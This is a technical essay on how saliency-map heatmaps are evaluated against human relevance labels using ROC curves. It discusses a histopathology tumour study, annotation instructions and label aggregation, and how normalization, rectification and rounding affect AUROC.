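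The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output back to the pixels. In the final, fully connected layer, a neuron's share of the output could be positive or negative. In the convolutional layers, the researchers used a rule that passes relevance back only along positive contributions, in proportion to their size. Those layers can't turn positive relevance negative, so any negative score at a pixel comes from the final layer.

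### From pixel scores to cell scores

Hägele and colleagues made four choices between the raw heatmap and the ROC curve.

They first rectified the heatmaps, setting all negative scores to zero. The thresholds therefore covered only relevance in favour of cancer, and a healthy cell that counted strongly against cancer became indistinguishable from one that had no effect. Rectifying before averaging over a cell can also give a different score from rectifying afterwards. Suppose half of a cell's pixels score 0.2 and the other half −0.6. Averaging first gives −0.2, which rectification turns into 0. Rectifying first gives a mean of 0.1, so the cell ranks above cells with no relevance, even though on balance it counted against cancer. The paper refers to "rectified heatmaps", which suggests that rectification came first.

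Each cell then received a single score, the mean relevance within a circle around the point where the pathologist had marked it. The radius was half the diameter of an average cancer cell, which the researchers put at about 50 pixels after measuring one representative patch. Averaging makes sense because relevance was concentrated on particular structures, such as the nucleus and its membrane, while a pathologist labels the whole cell. But because the radius was the same for all cells, the circle around a small cell takes in some of the neighbouring tissue.

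Hägele and colleagues didn't score the tissue between cells. They explain that surrounding tissue and the arrangement of cells can be decisive in telling tumour from healthy tissue, but that a heatmap has no clear way to show this. (Vessels, dead tissue and artefacts, which had area labels, each counted as a single structure.) Leaving out the tissue between cells makes the test more lenient, because a heatmap can put any amount of relevance there without penalty. It also makes the test stricter on a heatmap that highlights every nucleus equally. Such a heatmap would do well in a pixel-by-pixel comparison with outlines of the cancer cells, since most of the irrelevant pixels would be background, but it scores 0.5 when the irrelevant parts are other cells.

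The last choice was how to scale the heatmaps. The network processes small patches, so the researchers had to assemble each tile's heatmap from many patch heatmaps. They divided all heatmaps by the maximum over all of them, which kept the tiles comparable. The sum of the scores in a patch represents the network's evidence for cancer there, so scaling each patch separately would have erased the differences between patches.

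Dividing every score by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so the ROC curve is the same as for the unscaled scores. Dividing each tile's scores by that tile's own maximum, which Hägele and colleagues avoided, can change a curve built from several tiles because it changes how cells from different tiles rank against each other. They did scale locally for the pictures in the paper, and they let neighbouring patches overlap by a tenth. The colours in those pictures therefore can't be compared from one place to another, unlike the scores behind the curve.

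### The baselines and the areas

A heatmap of only zeros or only ones scored 0.5, as it must. Randomly generated heatmaps scored 0.5 ± 0.0002 over 100 runs.

That spread looks too small. If $m$ cancer cells and $n$ other cells are in random order, the standard deviation of the AUROC is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}},$$

which is about 0.014 for the 820 cancer cells and 983 other cells of the breast tiles, and about 0.009 for the melanoma tiles. The variance for the breast tiles, which is the square of the standard deviation, is 0.00019, so perhaps the published figure is a variance. Either way, chance alone would rarely push the area more than 0.03 from 0.5.

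The heatmaps from all three networks clearly scored above the baselines. Hägele and colleagues describe the areas under the ROC curves for breast and lung cancer as high, but give the numbers only in the plot of the curves. The only area they state in the text for the main test is 94%, for melanoma, after they had removed two of the five tiles. They conclude that the heatmaps overlap substantially with the pathologist's labels and that the features the networks learned are consistent with histopathological knowledge.

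Constant and random heatmaps are weak baselines for this conclusion. Because the scaling preserved the differences between patches, a cell can rank high just because it lies in a patch that the network classifies as cancerous. Suppose one patch has ten cancer cells and two healthy ones, and another has two cancer cells and ten healthy ones. The network gives the first patch a high score for cancer and the second a low one, and the heatmap gives each cell the score of its patch. Of the 144 pairs of a cancer cell and a healthy cell, the cancer cell scores higher in 100, ties in 40 and scores lower in 4. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 120/144, or 0.83, even though the heatmap contains no information about which cells within a patch are cancerous.

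Tumours grow in clusters, so such a heatmap would probably score well on real tiles too. A better baseline would be the network's output probability for each patch. Hägele and colleagues show this probability map next to their heatmaps to illustrate how coarse it is. The 2019 supplement has ROC curves for Grad-CAM, which is finer than the probability map but coarser than relevance propagation. An ROC curve for the probability map would show how much of the area under the curve comes from classifying patches correctly and how much from finding the right cells inside them.

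### Why the melanoma curve flattened

The melanoma curve was worse than the other two at low thresholds. Hägele and colleagues looked at the curve for each of the five tiles and traced the problem to two that contained tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes, which are immune cells that have moved into the tumour. The pathologist hadn't labelled these as cancer cells, but they had small positive relevance scores.

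An invented example shows why this flattens only part of the curve. Of 100 cancer cells, 80 have high scores and 20 score zero, while 100 other cells all score zero. The curve rises straight up to a true positive rate of 0.8 and then slants to the top right corner, giving an area of 0.90. If 30 of the other cells are lymphocytes with a score of 0.05, the curve still rises straight to 0.8, because the lymphocytes score lower than the 80 high-scoring cancer cells. It then runs flat until the false positive rate reaches 0.3, because the lymphocytes score higher than the remaining 20 cancer cells, and the area falls to 0.87.

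Without the two tiles, the melanoma area rose to 94%. This supports the explanation that the lymphocytes caused most of the problem, but it isn't a new score for the melanoma network. The researchers chose which tiles to remove after seeing that these tiles had lowered the result, and removing the worst tiles raises almost any average. Lymphocytes also occur in ordinary melanoma slides, so a network that a hospital might use has to work on slides that contain them. A score for tumours without lymphocytes would require setting that restriction first and then labelling new tiles.

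The result is also weak evidence because it comes from only five tiles. The melanoma curve is based on 3,961 cells, but cells on one tile share a patient, stain and kind of tissue, so errors in their scores tend to be correlated. Two unusual tiles changed the shape of the curve.

It is less clear why the lymphocytes received positive relevance. Hägele and colleagues point out that if most tumour samples contain these cells and few healthy samples do, a network may learn to treat them as a sign of cancer. In that case the heatmap correctly showed what the network used, but the ROC analysis counted it as an error. The size of the circles could also explain the result. Lymphocytes are usually smaller than cancer cells, and infiltrating lymphocytes lie among the cancer cells, so a circle sized for a cancer cell but placed on a lymphocyte could include relevance from a neighbouring cancer cell.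 Repeating the analysis with smaller circles would help to tell the two explanations apart, as would running the network on patches with lymphocytes but no tumour.

### If the network doesn't need every cancer cell

Hägele and colleagues explicitly base their test on the assumption that an optimal model for identifying tumour "will take into account all cancer cells". They reason that slides vary a great deal, so a classifier that relies on cell shapes should use every occurrence of the relevant cell type to be reliable.

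But the network's training didn't require this. Each patch had a single label, and a network can often get that label right from a few unmistakable cells. Suppose a patch has 40 cancer cells and 40 others, and the network relies on the 10 cancer cells with the largest and most irregular nuclei. A heatmap that reports this correctly gives those 10 cells positive scores and the other 70 cells zero. A quarter of the cancer cells then outscore every other cell and the rest tie with them, so the AUROC is

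$$\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac34 \times \tfrac12 = 0.625.$$

If every tumour patch contains some of these conspicuous cells and no healthy patch does, the network classifies every patch correctly. So a completely accurate heatmap of a perfect classifier can score 0.625. If a network instead recognized tumours from the tissue between the cells, a correct heatmap would give every cell zero and score only 0.5.

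If the premise is true, a low area means that something is wrong with the network or the heatmap, although it doesn't show which. If the premise is false, both may be fine. The premise seems more reasonable as a goal for a medical tool than as a description of what networks learn. A doctor might well prefer a network that uses all the cancer cells, because it should still work when the conspicuous ones are missing. If the premise is treated as a goal, the area measures how close the network, as represented by the heatmap, comes to meeting it.

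### Comparing networks with the same labels

Hägele and colleagues also used the curve to compare networks, which is less demanding because the labels and the heatmap method stay the same.

Hägele and colleagues compared two networks using 2,116 breast-tissue images in which the label depended only on the cell in the centre. The first network, trained on the images without shifting them, concentrated its relevance in the middle of the picture and sometimes missed cancer cells elsewhere. The second, trained on random crops of 120 × 120 pixels, spread its relevance more evenly, and the AUROC of its heatmaps against the pathologist's labels was 5% higher on seven held-out tiles. Hägele and colleagues call this difference a trend, and seven tiles are too few to support a much stronger claim. Training on centred cells plausibly explains both the cancer cells the first network missed and its heatmaps'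 lower agreement with the labels.

The other comparison is harder to interpret. The researchers trained one melanoma network with equal numbers of tumour and healthy patches in each training batch and another with 80% tumour patches. According to the 2019 supplement, the second network found more of the tumour patches (recall was 0.92 rather than 0.88) but was slightly less precise (0.95 rather than 0.97). Its heatmaps had almost no negative relevance, while those of the balanced network had both positive and negative relevance. Hägele and colleagues think the ROC curve also reflects the higher recall. Part of the difference between the ROC curves may come from rectification, which erases the order among cells with negative scores. The balanced network had many such cells, whereas a network with almost only positive scores loses very little.

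### The mark in the corner

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues added a false clue to every cancer patch by replacing a 5 × 5 pixel square in the top left corner with a single colour close to those of the stain. The mark covered 25 of each patch's 40,000 pixels and was hardly visible in some patches. A network trained on these patches reached 100% accuracy on the test set, which had the same mark. Its heatmaps were centred on the mark instead of on the cells, both in single patches and when the researchers averaged all heatmaps of a class.

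Judged by accuracy alone, the network would have seemed an excellent tumour detector. Measuring accuracy would reveal the fault only with labelled patches that lacked the mark, whereas a single heatmap was enough to make one suspect it. The heatmaps don't quite prove that the network ignored the cells. Erasing the mark and running the network again would test that directly.

Hägele and colleagues judged these heatmaps by eye and didn't compute an ROC curve for them, but it's easy to estimate roughly. If all the relevance is in the corner, nearly every cell scores zero, so cancer cells and other cells tie and the area under the curve is about 0.5. A heatmap method that ignored the network and highlighted large, dark nuclei could score far higher on the same patches, even though it would hide the fault that the first heatmap reveals. The low score would still be a useful warning about the network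 if one already trusted the heatmap.

A related experiment left dead tissue, or necrosis, out of the melanoma training data. The network gave positive relevance to half of the necrotic regions the researchers examined, and in their example heatmap, large parts of the necrosis looked like cancer. In this case, comparing the heatmap with labels would have revealed the problem, because necrotic tissue isn't cancer.

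### Heatmaps and pathologists since then

Recent studies often use whole slides, each with thousands of patches but only one label, such as whether the patient survived. The network gives each patch a weight, called its attention, and uses these weights to combine the patches. Researchers then display the weights as a heatmap.

Pathologists still check such heatmaps, though they don't always score them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging deep learning for prognostic stratification of hepatocellular carcinoma using histopathological images*, asked two pathologists whether areas of high attention matched relevant features of liver cancer, such as dense tumour cells or necrosis. The pathologists did not know the patients' outcomes or the model's predictions, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Their judgement was qualitative, so there is no score to compare with another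 method. Wu and colleagues had also converted the attention values to percentile ranks and scaled these to run from 0 to 1. Ranking each slide separately would make every slide show the full range from blue to red, even when its raw values barely differ.

Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, test heatmaps without expert labels. Klauschen and Müller worked on both this paper and the 2020 tumour study. The paper uses a version of the deletion test that removes a slide's patches twice, once from the highest score to the lowest and once from the lowest to the highest. The larger the area between the two curves, the better the heatmap reflects what the model relies on. Across ten datasets, attention heatmaps did poorly in almost all cases, while layer-wise relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients and a method that perturbs the input did consistently better.

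This finding weakens the kind of check that Wu and colleagues carried out, since their model is also attention-based. A pathologist may recognize meaningful tissue in the red areas even if the model's prediction depends on something else. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, because experts tend to interpret a heatmap in line with what they expect. For one model, which predicts gene activity, they relied on measurements instead of expert judgment. They compared its heatmaps with spatial transcriptomics, a technique that records gene activity at many points in the tissue, and found that the two can correlate.

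## What do the human labels measure?

A relevance label records what a person considered relevant while following an instruction. In the tumour study, the pathologist marked cancer cells, so the lymphocytes counted as irrelevant, even though they may have helped the network recognize tumours. If the instruction had been to mark everything in the tissue that suggests a tumour, some lymphocytes might have counted as relevant, and the same heatmaps would have had a different ROC curve.

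### The object, enough evidence, or all the evidence

The simplest instruction is to mark the object. An annotator outlines the cat in a photograph without considering what makes it recognizable as a cat. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) assembles eight labelled image datasets for testing saliency maps, and three of them use an outline of the subject, such as a pet, in place of a human explanation.

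Other instructions ask annotators to mark evidence for the answer, either just enough to justify it or everything that supports it. In *ERASER* (2019), a collection of text datasets by DeYoung and colleagues, the marked passages should be sufficient for the answer but may leave out other evidence, so the team also collected complete marks for some of the test data.

Someone who needs only enough evidence that the review "A dull plot, wooden acting and a tedious ending" is negative might mark only "dull". Someone who needs all the evidence would also mark "wooden" and "tedious". Suppose a *broad map* scores "tedious" 0.9, "wooden" 0.8, "dull" 0.7, "acting" 0.3, "plot" 0.2, "ending" 0.1 and the other three words 0. A *narrow map* scores "dull" 1 and every other word 0.

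| Instruction | Relevant words | AUROC of broad map | AUROC of narrow map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark enough evidence | dull | 0.75 | 1 |
| Mark all the evidence | dull, wooden, tedious | 1 | 0.67 |

When "dull" is the only word labeled relevant, the broad map ranks two of the eight other words, "wooden" and "tedious", above it. Both count as false positives although they are good evidence. With complete labels, the broad map is the better one.

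### Seven instructions for the same sentences

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how much the instruction matters. For each of seven instructions, they had three people mark the important words in the same 100 sentences from movie reviews. Some instructions asked for words or parts that "support" the reviewer's sentiment or are "critical" for predicting it. Two came with example annotations, of either single words or longer phrases. The most precise instruction told annotators to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident about the sentiment.

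Chiang and Lee then computed word scores for a language model with five saliency methods. For each sentence they selected the top-scoring words, as many as the annotators had marked on average, and measured agreement with the closest of the three annotators. Their measure was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Four of the seven instructions show the pattern:

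| Instruction | Share of words marked | Stop words among marked words | Agreement with Integrated Gradients | Agreement with gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal lowers confidence | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Words that support the sentiment | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Examples with single words | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Examples with phrases | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

(Stop words are common words such as "the" and "is".) The share of marked words more than doubles from the first row to the last. Of the five methods, Integrated Gradients agreed best with the labels under two of the seven instructions and came third under the other five. The model and the word scores were the same throughout, so a researcher could reach either ranking by choosing how to word the task. However, the differences between methods are small for a sample of 100 sentences. In a second dataset,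 of common-sense questions, the removal instruction again led to the fewest marked words, and the phrase examples again led to more marked words than the single-word examples. Chiang and Lee report that the methods' agreement with the labels followed a somewhat different pattern there.

Annotators also agreed most on the reviews when given the removal instruction, while example annotations did not improve agreement. But the instruction can fail when the evidence is redundant. Without "dull", the review above still has "wooden" and "tedious" and is just as clearly negative, so an annotator who followed the instruction literally might mark nothing.

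Annotators in these experiments knew the correct answer and marked the evidence for it. A saliency map usually explains the answer the model gave. If the model classifies a negative review as positive, its map may highlight whatever led to that mistake, while the labels mark the evidence that the review is negative. Researchers who include misclassified inputs are therefore partly measuring the model's accuracy.

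Labels can also reflect carelessness. Chiang and Lee recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. When they admitted anyone with an approval rate above 80%, about 17% of the submissions for the common-sense questions had no marked words, although the instructions said that such submissions would be rejected. Some people marked only the first word. Chiang and Lee hand-picked reliable annotators for their comparison of instructions, but users of existing datasets often can't check who marked the words. According to their review, none of the seven datasets in *ERASER* came with both the annotators' qualifications and detailed instructions.

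### Boxes, outlines, points and words

The form of the mark determines how many parts count as irrelevant. Suppose an X-ray image of a suitcase has 10,000 pixels, and a knife lying diagonally across it covers 400 of them. One annotator outlines the knife, another draws a box around it that covers 2,000 pixels, and a third clicks on ten points of the knife. One saliency map highlights exactly the knife, and another highlights the whole box evenly.

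| Label | Relevant pixels | Irrelevant pixels | AUROC, knife highlighted | AUROC, box highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 400 | 9,600 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Box | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Ten points | 10 | 9,990 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The box label marks 1,600 background pixels as relevant. The map of the knife gives them the same score as the rest of the background, so four fifths of the relevant pixels only tie with the irrelevant ones. Box labels therefore favour coarse maps over precise ones.

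Point marks cause the opposite error, since 390 pixels of the knife count as irrelevant. This barely lowers AUROC because the map ranks the other 9,600 irrelevant pixels correctly. Precision drops much more because only 10 of the 400 highlighted pixels count as relevant.

Sentences have few words, so each label matters more. With two relevant words and nine irrelevant ones, there are only 18 pairs, and each misranked pair lowers AUROC by about 0.06. An annotator who highlights "wooden acting" instead of "wooden" also labels "acting" as relevant, which changes every pair that includes it. Language models often split words into pieces, so researchers have to combine the pieces' scores before they can use a word's label. Chiang and Lee used the highest score among the pieces.

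*Saliency-Bench* includes both box and outline labels, but comparing its datasets doesn't isolate the effect of the label type, because the pictures and tasks also differ. With one network, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the box in 70% of security X-rays and inside the outline in only 22% of everyday photographs.

### Ten people's marks instead of one outline

An outline treats every pixel of a cat as equally relevant. To see whether people do the same, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, asked ten people per image to circle the areas that explain the object. Adding up the ten sets of marks gives a graded mask, in which a pixel that nine people circled counts for more than a pixel that one person circled. Mohseni and colleagues removed marks outside the object's exact outline, because hand-drawn marks are imprecise.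 For living things, annotators tended to circle the face.

Mohseni and Ragan (2018) used a stricter instruction in an earlier version of the benchmark, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*. They asked people for the area most important for recognizing the object, or the part they couldn't recognize it without. They tested LIME, a method that removes patches of the image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. On 100 images, its precision was 0.39 and its recall was 0.58. They attribute the low precision to LIME highlighting irrelevant regions, and in their example two of these are outside the cat. Highlighting parts of the object that nobody considered essential may also have lowered the precision.

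In the 2021 study, Mohseni and colleagues compared the graded masks with yes/no outlines on 100 pictures of cats and dogs. They scored Grad-CAM maps by mean absolute error, the average absolute difference between map and mask over all pixels, which needs no threshold but depends on the size of the scores. If a map is bright on the face and dark on the tail, each tail pixel has an error of almost 1 when compared with the outline, but only about 0.1 when compared with the graded mask if one person in ten circled the tail.

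The two kinds of score correlated at 0.90, so maps that scored well on one usually scored well on the other. The scores also differed significantly in a regression test, which Mohseni and colleagues take as evidence that the graded masks contain additional information. The test is weak evidence for this, because a graded mask is dimmer than an outline and would shift the errors even if the gradation carried no information.

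In a more informative comparison, Mohseni and colleagues asked 200 other people to rate how well the heatmaps explained the object. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with scores based on graded masks and at 0.27 with scores based on outlines. The published p-values are 0.002 for the stronger correlation and below 0.001 for the weaker one, which can't both be right if the correlations cover the same images. Scores based on graded masks therefore match people's ratings more closely, but they still account for less than a fifth of the variation in those ratings.

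The ratings are also biased, because raters paid little attention to highlighted background and were more critical when part of the object was missing. A method could therefore get good ratings by highlighting too much.

### Turning several opinions into one label

An ROC curve requires yes/no labels, so anyone using a graded mask must choose how many annotators need to mark a part for it to count as relevant. Suppose three annotators mark the earlier review. Annotator 1 marks "dull", "wooden" and "tedious", annotator 2 marks only "dull", and annotator 3 marks "dull" and "wooden acting".

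| Rule | Relevant words | AUROC of broad map | AUROC of narrow map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection: all three marked it | dull | 0.75 | 1 |
| Majority: at least two marked it | dull, wooden | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Union: anyone marked it | dull, wooden, tedious, acting | 1 | 0.63 |

Majority voting and the union both discard the number of people who marked each word. One person marked "tedious", so majority voting gives it the same label as "and", which nobody marked, while the union gives it the same label as "dull", which everyone marked. The choice of rule determines which map scores higher.

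One alternative is to compute the AUROC against each annotator's labels separately and average the results. The broad map scores 1, 0.75 and 0.83, with a mean of 0.86, and the narrow map scores 0.67, 1 and 0.67, with a mean of 0.78. The separate scores also show that the narrow map does better against annotator 2's labels, which a merged label hides.

A majority vote can tie when the number of annotators is even. In the lung scans of *Saliency-Bench*, up to four radiologists marked each nodule and at least half had to agree, so two votes out of four were enough.

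### Disagreement about hate speech

People disagree more when the task is a matter of judgement. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets of online comments in which annotators had marked the words that made a comment offensive or hateful. The English dataset has about 20,000 posts with three annotators each, and the Portuguese one has 7,000 comments with two experts each. Krippendorff's alpha for the marked words (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) was 0.49 in English and 0.62 in Portuguese.

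Some of this disagreement arises because annotators classify the post differently. In one example, two annotators called a post hate speech, while the third called it only offensive and marked a somewhat different set of words. Merging their marks combines the evidence for two different classifications.

Muscato and colleagues trained language models to classify the comments while steering their attention, the weights the models place on each word, towards the human marks. These marks took several forms. A *hard* label was a majority vote, a *soft* label gave each word a continuous value that reflected all the annotators, and intermediate forms included the union of the annotators' marks. They then compared the models' attention with human marks using two hard measures, a form of IoU and word-level $F_1$, which require selecting words first. Their soft measure, the area under the precision-recall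 curve, is soft only in that it accepts continuous attention weights. It still requires yes/no labels, as an ROC curve does.

They conclude that both kinds of measure generally favour softer labels, but their results for agreement with human marks are more mixed. In English, one of the models trained on soft labels had the highest word-level $F_1$ (0.68) and precision-recall area (0.80). In Portuguese, a model trained on majority votes was best on all three measures. The best IoU in English, 0.56, came from a model trained on a random sample of words, which suggests that IoU is a poor guide to whether a model has learned what people consider relevant.

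IoU and precision-recall area ranked two versions of the same model in opposite orders. The version trained on majority votes scored 0.14 on IoU and 0.75 on precision-recall area, while the one trained on the union scored 0.50 and 0.24. Muscato and colleagues used a single random seed, so small differences between models may be accidental, but these differences are large.

### How well would a person score?

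If annotators disagree, no map can match all of them, so an AUROC of 1 is the wrong standard. In the gaze research described earlier, Bylinskii and colleagues scored one viewer against the rest to get a human reference level. We can do the same for relevance labels by treating one annotator's marks as a saliency map with scores of 1 and 0, and computing its AUROC against each of the other annotators' marks. Averaging the results over all the annotators gives the reference level.

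A map with only two values has a single point between the corners of the ROC plot, so the area is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2}.$$

Annotator 1 marked two of annotator 3's three relevant words and one of the six irrelevant ones, which gives (1 + 2/3 − 1/6)/2 = 0.75. The average over all such comparisons in the review example is 0.76. Scoring each person against the majority vote of all three would raise this to 0.87, partly because each person's own marks count toward the majority. The reference therefore has to exclude the person being scored.

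A saliency map can exceed the human level. Suppose a map gives each word the number of annotators who marked it, so "dull" gets 3, "wooden" 2, "tedious" and "acting" 1, and the rest 0. Its average AUROC against the three annotators is 0.98, far above the human level of 0.76, because it combines their choices and so depends less on any one person's habits. Even this map can't reach 1, because annotator 1 marked "tedious" but not "acting", and annotator 3 did the reverse. *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* (2026) similarly reports that models sometimes matched the combined attention of people reading program code better than individual readers did, and warns that this doesn't make a model "more human" than the readers.

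The tumour study has no such reference level. A second pathologist's labels for the same cells would have shown how much of the gap between the heatmaps' scores and a perfect score was within the range of expert disagreement.

### Matching the highlights without the model

*A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) used ROC curves to compare human highlights with two maps, one from a model and one made without a model. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, as "People are riding bikes" follows from "Two men on bicycles competing in a race". In the dataset used, annotators had highlighted the words that explain the relation, with instructions to "focus on the non-obvious elements" and skip words that appear in both sentences. They highlighted 18% of the words.

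The model's map was the attention weights of a neural network trained on the task. The other map came from a simple heuristic that compares each word with every word in the other sentence and adds up how similar their meanings are, according to a standard table of word vectors. It leaves stop words out of the comparisons and gives them no score. On about 3,000 sentence pairs, the heuristic matched the human highlights well, as measured by ROC curves, while the network's attention did much worse and often fell on articles and punctuation.

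Nguyen and colleagues give numerical areas for the reverse comparison, which uses the heuristic's top words as the relevance labels. With cut-offs between 0.5 and 0.9, the AUROC was 0.63 to 0.65 for the human highlights and 0.52 to 0.57 for the network's attention. At a cut-off of 0.4, which makes many more words relevant, both fell below 0.5. By the formula above, an area of 0.65 means that people highlighted the heuristic's words about 30 percentage points more often than other words, which is a moderate match. Agreement varied widely between sentence pairs.

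The heuristic doesn't use the trained network or its answer, so it would produce the same map for an accurate network and a broken one. It does well because people's highlights are partly predictable from the sentences alone. Verbs, nouns and adjectives made up 73% of the highlighted words in the test data. If they also made up 40% of the other words, a map that gave them a score of 1 and all other words 0 would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.73 − 0.40)/2, or about 0.67. This map is a baseline for text, as the central blob is for photographs. If a saliency method doesn't score higher than the baseline, its AUROC is little evidence of anything beyond a preference for content words.

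Nguyen and colleagues propose using the heuristic to evaluate explanations where no human labels exist, and perhaps to steer a model's attention towards words that people find convincing. They also mention that words about animals and the outdoors are more common in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, which is a known flaw in the dataset. A network could rely on these words instead of comparing the sentences, and an accurate saliency map of that network would probably score poorly, as with the corner mark in the tumour study.

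## Which kinds of scaling change the curve of a single map?

Before evaluating attribution scores, researchers usually divide them by a maximum, stretch them to the range from 0 to 1, drop their signs or blur the map, and papers often call all of these steps "normalization". *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, for example, resizes every map if needed and scales it to the range from 0 to 1 before computing any metric. Of these two steps, only the resizing can change a single map's ROC curve, because it may change which parts score higher than others.

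### Scaling that preserves the order

Let $g$ be a strictly increasing function, meaning $g(a) > g(b)$ whenever $a > b$. Applying $g$ to every score in a map keeps their order and any ties, so $S(g(r), g(u)) = S(r, u)$ for every pair of a relevant part with score $r$ and an irrelevant part with score $u$. AUROC is the average of $S$ over all these pairs, so it doesn't change.

The whole curve stays the same too, because a threshold $t$ on the old scores selects exactly the parts that the threshold $g(t)$ selects on the new ones:

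$$\{i : a_i \ge t\} = \{i : g(a_i) \ge g(t)\}.$$

The same selections appear in the same order, with the same true and false positive rates, so neither the ROC curve nor the precision-recall curve changes.

Bylinskii and colleagues describe AUC as unaffected by "monotonic transformations", which is slightly too broad. A decreasing function is monotonic but reverses the order of the scores, and a function with flat stretches is monotonic in the usual sense but creates ties. The proof also requires the curve to use every distinct score as a threshold, and a coarse grid of thresholds leaves some out.

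Most common kinds of scaling are strictly increasing:

- Division by a positive constant, such as the map's maximum when that is positive.
- Min-max scaling, $(a_i - \min a)/(\max a - \min a)$, which subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range.
- Z-scores, $(a_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the map and $\sigma$ its standard deviation.
- Softmax, $e^{a_i}/\sum_j e^{a_j}$, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1.
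- Ranks, with 1 for the lowest score, provided that equal scores get equal ranks.

The maximum, the mean and the softmax denominator depend on the map but are the same for every part of it, so a single function $g$ applies to all the parts. They differ between maps, which matters when researchers pool several maps into one curve. Min-max scaling and z-scores are undefined for a map with the same score everywhere, because its range and standard deviation are zero.

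A less familiar scaling comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, a set of tests on neural networks whose weights the researchers set by hand. They divide the positive scores by the highest score and the negative scores by the size of the lowest, so that the map runs from −1 to 1:

$$t(a_i) = \begin{cases} a_i / a_+ & \text{if } a_i \ge 0,\\ a_i / |a_-| & \text{if } a_i < 0.\end{cases}$$

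Here $a_+$ is the highest score and $a_-$ is the lowest. This scaling treats positive and negative scores differently, but it is still strictly increasing because it preserves the order within each group and keeps every negative score below zero.

The table shows several treatments applied to the eight pixels from the first section, which are listed from highest to lowest raw score. Pixels A, B and C are labeled relevant.

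| Pixel | Raw | Min-max | Signs scaled separately | Rectified | Absolute value | Nearest 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| **B** | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −0.05 | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| F | −0.1 | 0.41 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| G | −0.3 | 0.29 | −0.38 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
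| H | −0.8 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | −1 |
| AUROC | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.80 | 0.667 | 0.90 |

A step that doesn't change the curve by itself can still change the effect of a later step. Taking absolute values after min-max scaling leaves the area at 0.867, because no score is negative any more, but taking them first lowers it to 0.667. In the raw map, A is slightly larger in magnitude than H, but separate scaling makes them 1 and −1. Taking absolute values then ties them, and the area falls to 0.633. If a paper lists its steps without their order, readers therefore can't tell how the steps affected the area.

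### Ties from rectification, clipping and rounding

Some operations never reverse two scores but make them equal. A pair that the map had ranked correctly then drops from a full win to half a win, and one that it had ranked wrongly rises from nothing to half. If an operation ties $W$ pairs that were correct and $L$ pairs that were wrong, the area changes by

$$\Delta\,\text{AUROC} = \frac{L - W}{2mn},$$

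where $m$ and $n$ are again the numbers of relevant and irrelevant parts. Ties between two relevant parts, or between two irrelevant ones, have no effect.

Rectification sets the scores of C, F, G and H to zero, which was already E's score. Before rectification, C scored higher than F, G and H but lower than E, so $W = 3$ and $L = 1$, and the area falls by 2/30, from 0.867 to 0.80.

Rounding to the nearest 0.5 has the opposite effect. It ties C with D, E and F. C originally scored below D and E but above F, so $L = 2$ and $W = 1$, and the area rises by 1/30, to 0.90. The rounded map contains less information than the original and is no better at locating relevant pixels. Its area is larger because each tie counts as half a correct comparison, and two of the three tied comparisons were wrong in the original.

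The effect depends erratically on the size of the steps:

| Rounding | AUROC |
|---|---|
| none | 0.867 |
| nearest 0.25 | 0.867 |
| nearest 0.5 | 0.90 |
| nearest 1 | 0.733 |

Rounding to steps of 0.25 ties one wrongly ordered pair and one correctly ordered pair, and their effects on the area under the curve cancel out. The curve changes, gaining a slanted segment, but the area stays the same.

Rounding often happens unnoticed, such as when someone saves a map as a greyscale image with 256 levels. This wouldn't change the curve for the eight pixels, because min-max scaling spreads their scores widely enough to keep all eight distinct. But if A scored 9,000 instead of 0.9, the other seven pixels would all round to level 0, and the area would fall to 0.667. Neither the outlier nor the min-max scaling changes the curve by itself, but together they bring the other scores so close that rounding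 merges them. Bylinskii and colleagues show a milder case, in which a gaze map with a small range of values has fewer distinct levels and therefore fewer points on its ROC curve.

Number formats cause the same problem at a smaller scale. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, which presents the LATEC benchmark of 17 saliency methods, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) strongly advise against storing maps at lower precision to save disk space. When they converted 64-bit scores to 32 bits, tiny scores were rounded to zero and some maps became zero everywhere. Such a map has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, whatever the original map's AUROC was. Softmax can do the same even at 64 bits, because $e^x$ becomes zero once $x$ drops below about −745. Two parts that score 800 and 900 below the maximum would end up tied at zero.

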